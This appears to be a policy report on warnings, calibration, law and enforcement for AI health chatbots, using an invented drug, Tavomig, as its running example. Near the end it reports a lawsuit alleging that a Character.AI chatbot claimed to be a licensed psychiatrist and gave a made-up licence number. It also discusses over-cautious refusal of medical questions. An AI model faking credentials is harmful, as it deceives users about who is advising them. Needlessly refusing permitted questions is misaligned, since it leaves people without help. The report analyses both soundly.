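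In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) suggests that disclaimers can backfire, increasing trust in an AI system by making it look honest and self-aware. The evidence for this is thin. Fifty-two people gave 378 ratings of short passages about finance, health and AI. The passages had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for the bold version, so the question was probably a poor measure of influence. The idea that disclaimers increase trust comes from participants' written comments. Some people may well react that way, but this study can't show that the reaction is common.

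A warning may work better if it also suggests something to do. Yu, Chen and colleagues (*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, 2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of AI answers about travel or services and about poor sleep. Half the participants saw the answers with source labels and a short panel. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals when appropriate.

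People who saw the additions were more inclined to check the answer (4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.41) and found the chatbot slightly less trustworthy (5.20 compared with 5.39). Their intention to rely on the answer didn't clearly change. More of them opened an optional panel of source information (42% compared with 27%), but with only 200 people this difference could be due to chance.

These results are mostly people's answers about what they would do, and the differences are small. The labels and the warning also appeared together, so either could have caused the differences. The labels had generic names like "authoritative source A" and did not lead to real sources, so a company that copied them would be inviting people to trust sources that don't exist.

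Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual one-sentence warning about mistakes or a series of cards explaining particular risks of AI, each with an example of a bad health answer. Participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance. Everyone then read the same five AI conversations about health.

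Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the standard line, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards that focused on health risks lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how language models produce such errors had no clear additional effect.

The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, which isn't a significant difference. People who knew more about AI, however, felt more confident if they had seen the cards. Those who knew less lost more trust but gained no confidence in their judgement. Lower trust may have been appropriate for some of them, but the researchers didn't test whether people got better at telling good answers from bad ones.

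In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people deal with false information from AI. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a warning can change one without changing the others. The older Chinese adults, for instance, were more willing to check the answer but about as willing to rely on it.

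Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with the standard warning as without it. In another, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements. Descriptions of where a system tended to fail were more promising. They helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task, though few studies have tested this.

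Some evidence also supports ordinary disclaimers. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment with conversational assistants in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. Disclaimers may therefore sometimes work, but a company that relies on one fixed sentence to protect its users has little evidence that it will.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, each labeled "90% sure." If 90 are right, the chatbot is well calibrated at that level, but if only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

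To measure calibration across a whole test, researchers can group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. If the same chatbot gives another 100 answers at "60% sure" and gets 60 right, that group has no gap, and the average gap is 10 points. This average is smaller than the gap for the answers people are most likely to trust.

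A chatbot's stated confidence can be well calibrated without helping users. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer, its confidence matches its accuracy, but users still can't tell which fifth of the answers to doubt. The label is in effect a general disclaimer that includes the accuracy rate. To be useful, the stated confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

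A chatbot can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular subjects. It might be right more often than it claims about common colds and less often than it claims about drug interactions, with the two errors cancelling out in the average. Someone who takes six medicines needs to know how often it is right about drug interactions.

### How to obtain a confidence estimate

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, group the methods for estimating a model's confidence into three families.

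The simplest method is for the developer to instruct the model to state its confidence in each answer, either as a percentage or in words. This can be used with any chatbot, but models are often overconfident, as they were in the test of psychiatric emergencies. Having the model work through its reasoning before it gives a percentage may help.

A developer can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. If the model is asked ten times whether two medicines are safe together and answers "no" eight times, the developer can treat that as 80% confidence. This requires a program that recognises when differently worded answers mean the same thing, and producing ten answers takes more computing than producing one. The method also can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. If the model learned a widespread myth, it may repeat the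 myth in all ten answers.

The remaining method uses the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Suppose it writes a drug's name in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 0.71 for the whole name. Their uncertainty score is one minus that, or 29%.

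These probabilities describe how likely the model is to choose particular words, which isn't quite the same as how likely the statement is to be true. A model might split the probability between "heart attack" and "cardiac event" when both are correct, or assign a high probability to a familiar falsehood.

A developer can correct a chatbot's confidence estimates if it has records of how often the answers are right. If answers marked "90% sure" are right only 70% of the time, the app can display 70% instead. The developer would need many questions with known answers, separate checks for important subjects, and new tests whenever the model changed. It could then tell a user how often the chatbot had been right about drug interactions in testing. That would still fall well short of approved labelling, but it would be based on test results instead of the chatbot's own estimate.

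### What is known about calibration in medicine

There is plenty of evidence that confidence doesn't always match accuracy in medicine, but much less on how large the mismatch is in current chatbots. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* cites research by Griot and colleagues on how well language models evaluate their own medical reasoning, and treats overconfidence as a measurable kind of failure.

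In the orthodontic study, at least one rater found overconfident wording in 19 of Gemini's 25 answers with safety concerns, but in none of Copilot's 17. Nearly all of those Copilot answers failed to send people for an examination or further assessment they needed. A developer who only searched for words like "definitely" would therefore catch many of Gemini's answers with safety concerns but miss Copilot's.

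None of these studies shows how often the best current chatbots are right when they tell ordinary users that they are 90% sure. Without that figure, users have as much reason to doubt such a percentage in an answer about a medicine as they would any other number without a source.

### What people do with expressed doubt

The wording of a warning may affect how much people rely on a wrong answer. In an early experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues (2024) had an AI system express doubt in either the first person or an impersonal form. According to Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the system when it was wrong, while "there is uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The system was simpler than today's chatbots, and people who see "I'm not sure" in every conversation could learn to ignore it. Still, the difference is a good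 reason to test the exact wording of a warning before using it.

Villavicencio and colleagues then tested whether more detailed confidence information helped. They gave 192 people with degrees, none of whom worked in medicine, eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting that showed the model's uncertainty for each word. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

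| Information shown | Final answers correct | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate, though scores for the AI's whole answer or for its steps made people less confident in their own. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, the opposite of what a warning should do. People who saw scores for each reasoning step clicked on fewer links and ran fewer searches, perhaps because seeing the scores felt like checking the answer.

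The researchers used typical confidence estimates and didn't select them for accuracy, so their results may not apply to good estimates. A high score beside a wrong answer will mislead even a reader who uses the score perfectly. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Developers should therefore check how accurate the estimates are before designing a way to show them.

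Words may also be more useful than a score because they can explain the doubt. Suppose someone asks whether they can take Tavomig, the invented migraine drug, with a herbal supplement. A chatbot could show "65% confident", but the user wouldn't know why it was unsure or what to do about it. It could instead write: "The labelling is clear that you shouldn't take Tavomig if you have heart disease. I couldn't find any research on taking it with this supplement, so I don't know if the two are safe together. A pharmacist may be able to check."

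The doubt in that answer comes from a lack of research, and a better model wouldn't remove it. In other cases the evidence exists but the chatbot may have misread it, or the user hasn't mentioned something that matters. A link to the source can help the user catch a misreading, and the chatbot can ask for missing details. The warning "AI can make mistakes" covers all of these problems but doesn't tell the user what to do about them.

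### When hedging does harm

A warning can also lead people to ignore good advice. Suppose a chatbot that is right 95% of the time answers 1,000 people, and a general disclaimer makes 100 of them ignore the answer. About 95 of those 100 will have ignored a right answer, and only five will have avoided a wrong one. The disclaimer does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is, on average, more than 19 times as bad as ignoring a right one.

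DeepSeek-V3.2 got nine of 24 answers wrong in the pancreatitis study. At that rate, if a disclaimer led 100 people to ignore an answer, about 63 would lose good advice and 37 would avoid bad advice. For the disclaimer to do as much good as harm, following a wrong answer would have to be only about 1.7 times as bad as ignoring a right one. The case for a general disclaimer therefore gets weaker as models improve, unless the remaining mistakes are much more dangerous than those the models no longer make.

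The calculation undervalues disclaimers in one way, because it assumes that people either follow an answer or ignore it, when many could check it. If the answer was right, they lose only a few minutes, so "check this with a pharmacist before you take it" is usually better than a sentence that only lowers trust. People who turn away from a chatbot also need another source. The risk cards made people less inclined to prefer AI over a search engine for medical questions, but web search didn't make people more accurate in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

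Sending everyone to a doctor has drawbacks too. Some people ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor or can't get an appointment, and a referral alone doesn't help them. If people with minor complaints follow the advice, they may take appointments that others need more.

Cautious answers can also leave out information. Flathers and colleagues asked models an open question about a case of binge-eating disorder. The models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for the disorder, in 92% of answers to clinicians, compared with only 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure was 79%, so the models had the information. But a patient who doesn't know that a drug exists is unlikely to ask about it. Suggesting therapy first can be reasonable, and the researchers didn't treat any answer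 as the correct one.

Developers can test for these harms by showing people right and wrong answers, with and without a warning. A good warning should make people much less likely to follow the wrong answers and only slightly less likely to follow the right ones. An experiment that measures only trust, or shows only right answers, can't detect this difference.

The effect of warning users that an answer may be wrong also depends on the advice. If a chatbot tells someone with a sudden, severe headache to call an ambulance, adding that it may be wrong could cause a fatal delay, while an unnecessary call would usually do much less harm. But if it tells them to rest at home, the same warning could save their life by leading them to seek care.

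## What the law already requires of AI answers, and free-speech limits

Several American states already require clinics or technology companies to disclose their use of AI in healthcare. Most of these laws are meant to let people know that a machine is involved. None of those described here requires a general chatbot to warn users that a drug can cause heart attacks, or that its answer about the drug may be wrong. A legislature that wanted to require either warning would have to consider the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it.

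### California's laws

California passed Assembly Bill 3030 in 2024, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) treats it as current law. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. According to the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*, each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. This notice must come at the start of an email, throughout an online chat, and at both the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is anything a licensed health professional has read and reviewed.

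Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient with heart disease that Tavomig, the invented migraine drug, is safe for them. The clinic has complied with AB 3030 if the screen shows that AI wrote the message and gives the nurse's phone number. The patient hasn't learned about the drug's risks or the chance that the answer is wrong, but can call the nurse to ask. If the same patient asks ChatGPT at home, AB 3030 doesn't apply, because OpenAI isn't a clinic.

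A second California law does apply to AI companies. California already barred unlicensed people from using titles that imply a medical licence. *Assembly Bill No. 489* (LegiScan, 2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, extends those bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such titles in its advertising or replies. It also bars wording that suggests a licensed human is giving the advice. A chatbot called "Dr Ana, your online physician" would probably break this law, but one with no title could give the same dangerous answer about Tavomig without breaking it or having to add a notice.

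California enacted more health AI laws in the autumn of 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that one of them, AB 1979, covers the confidentiality of medical information that people share with healthcare chatbots. The July version of the bill included only chatbots that companies market as supporting health services, so it might not have applied to a general chatbot.

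The other, SB 503, comes closer to requiring developers to disclose how uncertain an answer is. It is mainly about bias in software that helps clinicians make decisions. Developers must describe the software's known or reasonably foreseeable risks and explain how they evaluated its performance and limitations. But they give this information to the clinics that use the software, much as drug companies write their labelling mainly for prescribers. SB 503 doesn't require them to write a version for patients.

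### Other states and the European Union

Texas also requires healthcare providers to tell patients in writing whenever they use AI in diagnosis or treatment, with a narrow exception for emergencies, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *4 states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). That would include software the patient never talks to, such as a program that reads scans. Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026.

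Another large group of recent laws concerns chatbots. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, which runs to about July 2026, counts twelve chatbot laws enacted in eleven states that year. The examples below come mainly from a law firm's review, Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), and the New York example is from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

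| Law and effective date | Who must comply | Main duties | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law, November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Regular reminders that the user is talking to AI; crisis referrals | Machine speaking; danger of self-harm |
| Tennessee SB 1580, July 2026 | Developers and deployers of AI | No claims that the system can act as a licensed mental health professional | False credentials |
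| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | Operators of AI companions and chatbot platforms | Disclosure of AI; suicide and self-harm protocols; safeguards for minors | Machine speaking; danger of self-harm |
| Idaho and Nebraska Conversational AI Safety Acts, July 2027 | Operators of public chatbots | Disclosure of AI; crisis protocols; no claims to provide professional mental healthcare | Machine speaking; danger of self-harm; false credentials |

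The crisis rules are the most similar to the drug rules, because going without help is a treatment risk. They also require the chatbot to respond to what the user has said, which a fixed notice can't do. But they apply only to suicide and self-harm. None of the laws in the table requires a chatbot to recognise a sudden, severe headache and tell the user to call an ambulance.

Headlines can make these laws sound stricter than they are. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Tennessee and Maine, but according to the law firms, Tennessee's law bans false claims about a chatbot's qualifications, and Maine's restricts how licensed therapists use AI. Vermont's law is closer to a ban. According to Manatt Health, a company there may not offer mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study.

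Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement to simplify parts of the Act before most of it took effect on 2 August 2026. The notice adds little for someone who has opened ChatGPT to ask about a rash, and it doesn't tell them how reliable the answer is. In the German sunscreen experiments, knowing that a machine was speaking lowered people's trust somewhat, but lower trust isn't the same as being better able to spot a wrong answer.

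### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes that the order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, including those requiring disclosures that could violate the First Amendment. The National Law Review reports that the order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state requirements. The list of onerous laws was due in March 2026, but Manatt Health found that the Commerce Department still hadn't published it months later.

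In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflicted. The proposal relies on implied preemption, the doctrine that federal law can displace conflicting state law even if Congress never said so. The International Center for Law & Economics objected that the established forms of this doctrine fit poorly with the FTC Act. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

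The law firm Spencer Fane explains that, under the same proposal, wrong answers caused by real technical limits would not by themselves violate the FTC Act, but overstating how rarely a system makes mistakes could be deceptive. A company wouldn't have to warn users that an answer about Tavomig may be wrong, but it would run a legal risk if it advertised its chatbot as almost never wrong about medicines.

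Congress could settle the matter by statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate those who deploy AI, so AB 3030's duties on clinics would probably survive, but a state law making developers publish error rates for health answers might not. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, called in November 2026 for a version that would leave more protective state laws in place. At the end of that month, none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws was a statute.

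### Proposals for stronger duties

Julian De Freitas and Glenn Cohen, two Harvard professors, argue for mandatory disclosure in *Disclosure, Humanizing, and Contextual Vulnerability of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). They say that some apps' chatbots lead people to use them in ways the makers didn't intend, and that this can endanger users' mental health. Someone might download a wellness app for breathing exercises and come to rely on its humanlike chatbot while depressed. On this view, a disclosure duty that applied only to products sold as therapy would fail to protect that person.

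Sharma and colleagues, who documented the fall in disclaimers, want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the clinical context. This is better than a fixed sentence, because a warning about an overdose could differ from one about a mild rash. But a law could more easily require a fixed sentence, since an inspector can check whether it is there. Judging whether a warning suits the context takes a medical opinion about each answer.

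In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon argue for judging a chatbot's answers by a standard of care, as courts judge a doctor's advice. Doctors may not prescribe heroin, but they may counsel a patient who uses it, and courts have required them to warn about dangerous interactions with illegal drugs. By the same principle, they say, a chatbot should explain how to test a drug for fentanyl and refer the user to a specialist, but not explain how to make methamphetamine.

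A standard of care would address both kinds of risk. A company could satisfy a notice rule by printing "AI can make mistakes" under a reckless recommendation of Tavomig. Under a standard of care, a court would consider whether a reasonably careful system would have asked about heart disease first. But as Etkin and Joralemon acknowledge, no court has yet said what a reasonable AI system would do, and until one does, developers would have to guess what the standard requires.

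New York's Senate Bill 7263 would be stricter. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that it would restrict "substantive" advice that a human would need a professional licence to give. Companies that own, operate or deploy chatbots could be liable for the damage, even if they disclosed that the chatbot isn't human. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), the bill's sponsor compares such a chatbot to a person who makes someone ill while impersonating a doctor. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill covers far more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends.

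The critic seems right about the text, because a chatbot that calls itself a machine can still give substantive medical advice. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026 and was still pending there. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on liability for AI tools that year, and none had passed when it wrote.

### The case against compelled warnings

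Opponents can point to the weak evidence that general disclaimers work, and to the risk that they put people off good advice. Liability may also lead a company that can't protect itself with a notice to refuse medical questions altogether, which would hurt people who can't get a doctor's appointment. Etkin and Joralemon share this worry, and say that refusing to answer questions about drug interactions drives patients to less reliable sources.

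A deeper objection is that the government would decide what the warning says. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They were objecting to the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, but the principle also applies to health. Officials who can require every chatbot to attach a warning to answers about a drug can also require a misleading one. A state government hostile to abortion might make chatbots exaggerate the dangers of mifepristone, and the next government might order them to omit real dangers.

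The free-speech objection is weaker when the warning comes from FDA-approved labelling, because state officials don't write it. The objection is much stronger for supplements, diets and symptoms, which have no such labelling, so officials would have to decide what is true. Most of the constitutional tests depend on a similar distinction between plain facts and disputed claims.

### How courts test speech rules

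In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. When a government restricts commercial speech, courts now ask four questions:

1. Is the speech about a lawful activity, and is it free of anything misleading? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
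4. Does the restriction go no further than necessary?

Suppose a state banned truthful advertisements for Tavomig because some viewers might ask for a drug they don't need. The state has a substantial interest in public health, and a ban might well reduce unnecessary prescriptions. But the state could require a warning instead, so the ban would probably fail on the fourth question. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Court struck down a similar restriction, which barred pharmacies from advertising particular drugs that they mixed to order. It rejected the argument that the government may keep truthful information from people because they might make bad decisions with it.

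Governments have more freedom to make a company add a fact. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let the state require the missing information. Under the test from that case, the required statement must be factual, uncontroversial and about the product or service on offer. The requirement must also be justified and not unduly burdensome. Courts have since used the test to uphold calorie counts on menus and country-of-origin labels on meat.

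The FTC's AI proposal contains a statement that might not qualify. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that a company could comply with both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's by telling users, prominently and persistently, that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of their expectations of accuracy. If a government required that statement, a company could deny that its system does this, and the statement would no longer be uncontroversial.

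*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows a limit of the lenient test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. The lenient test did not apply because the notice was about the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic.

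California had also required unlicensed centres to state that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court rejected this requirement even though the statement was true and concerned the centre's own service, like a chatbot's "I am not a doctor". California hadn't shown that the confusion it feared was more than hypothetical, and centres might have had to print the notice in as many as 13 languages on an advertisement that was itself only a few words long. A state that wanted a similar notice on every AI answer would need evidence of a real problem and would have to keep the notice short.

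### How the FDA defended its 2023 rule

Two comments on the FDA's rule for television and radio advertisements raised First Amendment objections. One opposed any compulsory major statement of a drug's risks, arguing that leaving out side effects doesn't make an advertisement misleading and that the need for a prescription already protects patients. The other opposed the requirement to present the risks in speech and text at the same time. It said the FDA would have to prove that every advertisement without this feature was misleading, and suggested that dictating an advertisement's format in advance might be an unlawful prior restraint (censorship before publication).

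The FDA answered that the major statement is a health and safety warning, a kind of disclosure that the Supreme Court described in *NIFLA* as long considered permissible. It also argued that the requirement meets the *Zauderer* test. In its view, the risk information is factual and uncontroversial because it comes from labelling based on data the agency has evaluated. The requirement is justified because it gives people an accurate impression of the drug and helps them make better-informed decisions. It isn't unduly burdensome, because companies keep control of the rest of the commercial and much of how they present the risks.

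The FDA used the Distraction Study's experimental results on showing the words on screen to argue that the requirement served its purpose and didn't drown out the company's message. It used the same evidence to argue that the rule would pass even the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

The FDA replied that a doctor isn't present for many of a patient's decisions about prescription drugs, such as whether to keep taking one. It also objected to letting companies advertise benefits while leaving others to explain the harms. It rejected the claim of prior restraint because companies don't need its permission before running an advertisement.

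The plan to end adequate provision for broadcast advertisements would be harder to defend. In *Joint FDA/HHS Initiative Targeting Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising Garners Much Attention*, Turow, Dunn and Florence expect drug companies to challenge the plan under the First Amendment. They also note that much of the research officials cited on the harm of drug advertising dates from the early 2000s, before the current standards for the major statement.

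Turow and colleagues also argue that the plan conflicts with section 502(n), because Congress wrote the major statement into that law and only Congress can remove it. This objection looks weaker, because the FDA could keep the major statement and also require fuller information, and the same section already requires a brief summary.

The free-speech objection is more serious because the FDA's arguments from 2023 would count against the plan. The agency said then that its rule didn't generally require longer advertisements and left companies room for their own message. Neither would be true of a new rule that required ten minutes of side effects. The agency also expects companies to cut back or stop some product advertising, which a court might see as evidence of an undue burden. A short, specially written summary would be much easier to defend.

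### What kind of speech is an AI answer?

When a drug company's chatbot recommends the company's drug Tavomig, the tests for commercial speech apply because the company is promoting something it sells. An unsponsored ChatGPT answer to the same question is different because courts mainly reserve the term "commercial speech" for speech that proposes a sale, and OpenAI isn't offering to sell the drug. Charging for a subscription probably doesn't change this, since newspaper articles don't become commercial speech just because readers pay for the newspaper.

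OpenAI sells ChatGPT, though, and its claims about how well ChatGPT answers medical questions help sell it. A state could therefore more easily require OpenAI to show test results on its subscription page than to add a sentence to every answer.

Calling a chatbot's answer professional speech wouldn't help regulators much, because in *NIFLA* the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. States may still regulate professional conduct that involves speech, which is why they can require a surgeon to explain the risks before a patient agrees to an operation. A chatbot is more like a doctor when it asks about the user's history, names a diagnosis and recommends a dose than when it explains what migraine is, as a medical book would. The Medical Board of California says AI may not practise medicine, which includes diagnosing patients, but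 it isn't clear that courts would apply this to a general chatbot's answer.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. One of its chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. Manatt Health notes that the state is seeking a court order without first having to prove that a patient was harmed. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health wrote. Even if the state wins, the ruling might do little to clarify the law for chatbots that never claim a licence.

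Courts could also treat an AI system as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the same company after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and let product liability claims proceed. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it allowed those claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app, as opposed to ideas expressed in it. Etkin and Joralemon may therefore go too far in taking it as a sign that courts may soon judge AI advice as a product. A health app that never asks about other medicines might have such a defect, but a false sentence about one drug is harder to separate from the ideas it expresses.

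The opposing view is that AI output deserves full free-speech protection. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites two Supreme Court cases to argue against regulating what chatbots say. *Brown* (2011) protected video games, and *Moody* (2024) recognised that a platform can express itself by selecting and arranging other people's posts. Neither case involved text that a machine composes for one user, so a court could extend them to chatbots or decide that they don't apply.

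In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in court, partly on First Amendment grounds, and a federal court put enforcement on hold. The legislature replaced the law in May, before any court had decided whether it was constitutional.

With the main question still open, the safest notice for a state to require is probably a short statement that AI wrote the answer. It is factual and leaves the company free to say anything else. Requiring "I am not a doctor" under every answer is riskier after *NIFLA*, especially since a state would struggle to find experiments showing that such sentences help. A measured error rate, such as how often the system misses serious drug interactions, would be more informative for users and concerns the company's own product. But the company could dispute the test, so the state would need a method that experts broadly accept.

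A law requiring chatbots to give a drug's main risks whenever they recommend it would come closest to the drug-advertising rules, and the approved labelling could supply the facts. It would be the hardest of these to defend if courts gave unpaid answers full free-speech protection. The state would then have to show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way to serve it. A company that already warned most users about heart attacks could argue the law was unnecessary.

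## How the rules could be enforced

A law that made chatbots name a drug's main risks would do little good if nobody could tell when they left one out. The FDA can look at the advertisements it regulates because drug companies have to send it copies. No regulator receives copies of chatbots' answers, and there are far too many for anyone to read.

### How the FDA polices advertisements

A drug company must send each new advertisement to OPDP, the FDA's drug promotion office, when the advertisement first runs. According to the FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the company attaches Form 2253 and normally doesn't need the agency's approval. The FDA has told consumers that it sees many advertisements at about the same time they do.

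However, the FDA may require a company to get its advertisements approved as part of an action against it. Companies must also submit advertisements in advance for drugs with accelerated approval, which the agency grants on earlier evidence than usual.

Any company can ask OPDP, the FDA's drug-promotion office, to comment on a draft. The office aims to reply within 45 days for the main advertisements that launch a new drug, though some recent reviews have taken longer, according to the FDA's *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics*. In 2012 the agency proposed requiring advance review of six types of "high risk and high impact" television advertisements, as the National Law Review reported. The proposal doesn't appear on the FDA's current list of guidance.

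If OPDP objects to an advertisement, it usually sends an untitled letter, which describes the violation and asks the company to stop. It reserves warning letters, which threaten legal action, for more serious cases. Neither letter carries a fine. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* (2025) notes that companies can't challenge these letters in court, because judges don't treat them as final decisions. The FDA generally publishes the letters, though, which can still hurt a company.

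A company that ignores a letter risks a misbranding charge. Under section 502 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a misleading advertisement makes the drug "misbranded", and selling a misbranded drug is illegal. The government can then ask a court to stop the company, and it can also seek penalties or seize the drug. If the maker of Tavomig, the invented migraine drug, kept hiding the heart risk in its commercials, officials could in principle seize the tablets in its warehouse. A chatbot company sells no drug that officials could seize, so a rule for AI answers would need its own penalty.

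### Thirty years of letters

FDA's OPDP received more than 140,000 promotional pieces in 2022 and issued four enforcement letters, or about one for every 35,000 pieces, according to figures in the office's newsletter, *The Brief Summary*.

HHS says that the FDA sent more than 130 enforcement letters a year in the late 1990s and just three in 2023. The 2023 figure looks slightly low. The FDA's own list, *Untitled Letters*, has four dated 2023, and the agency has said that it also sent one warning letter that year. The total of five matches the count in *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025), a review by the law firm Hall Render. Even with five letters, the fall was more than 95%.

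| Period | Enforcement letters about drug promotion |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | More than 130 a year |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 5 (3 by HHS's count) |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 74 to manufacturers |
| January to late July 2026 | At least 22 |

Better advertisements could explain some of the decline, but so could a more cautious FDA. RAPS's *OPDP Enforcement Letters in 2018* notes that the downturn coincided with the settlement of a case about off-label marketing. That settlement followed two court decisions limiting the government's power to stop truthful promotion. If the FDA expected to lose on free-speech grounds, it had reason to send fewer letters.

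### The campaign that began in September 2025

On 9 September 2025 the FDA announced that it was sending thousands of letters to drug companies, along with about 100 "cease-and-desist" letters. Unlike the cease-and-desist letters, the thousands were copies of a general notice telling every company with an approved drug to remove any advertising that broke the rules. The law firm Covington notes that the notice didn't allege any specific violation, so receiving one isn't evidence that a company did anything wrong.

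The specific letters are the better measure of enforcement. *2025 Year in Review* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, counts 74 letters to manufacturers that year, 64 untitled and 10 warning letters. The FDA issued 61 of them on 9 September, according to EMARKETER's *FDA Drug Ad Enforcement Surged in 2025* (2026). That day it also sent 58 warning letters about advertisements for compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA hasn't approved. Most of those were for weight loss.

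Forty-two of the 74 letters to manufacturers concerned television commercials. The FDA often objected to visuals during the major statement, including dancing, romantic meetings and quick camera movements. In several untitled letters, distracting visuals were the only violation the FDA alleged.

In two of the warning letters, the FDA went further and held Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk responsible for what doctors said on an Oprah Winfrey programme about weight-loss drugs. Executives from both companies appeared on the programme, and the doctors had received money from the companies. But King & Spalding says the companies hadn't sponsored the programme and the doctors appeared to be speaking independently. If the FDA applied the same reasoning to chatbots, a manufacturer that paid an AI company for something else might have to answer for what the chatbot said about its drug, though a court could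 well reject that.

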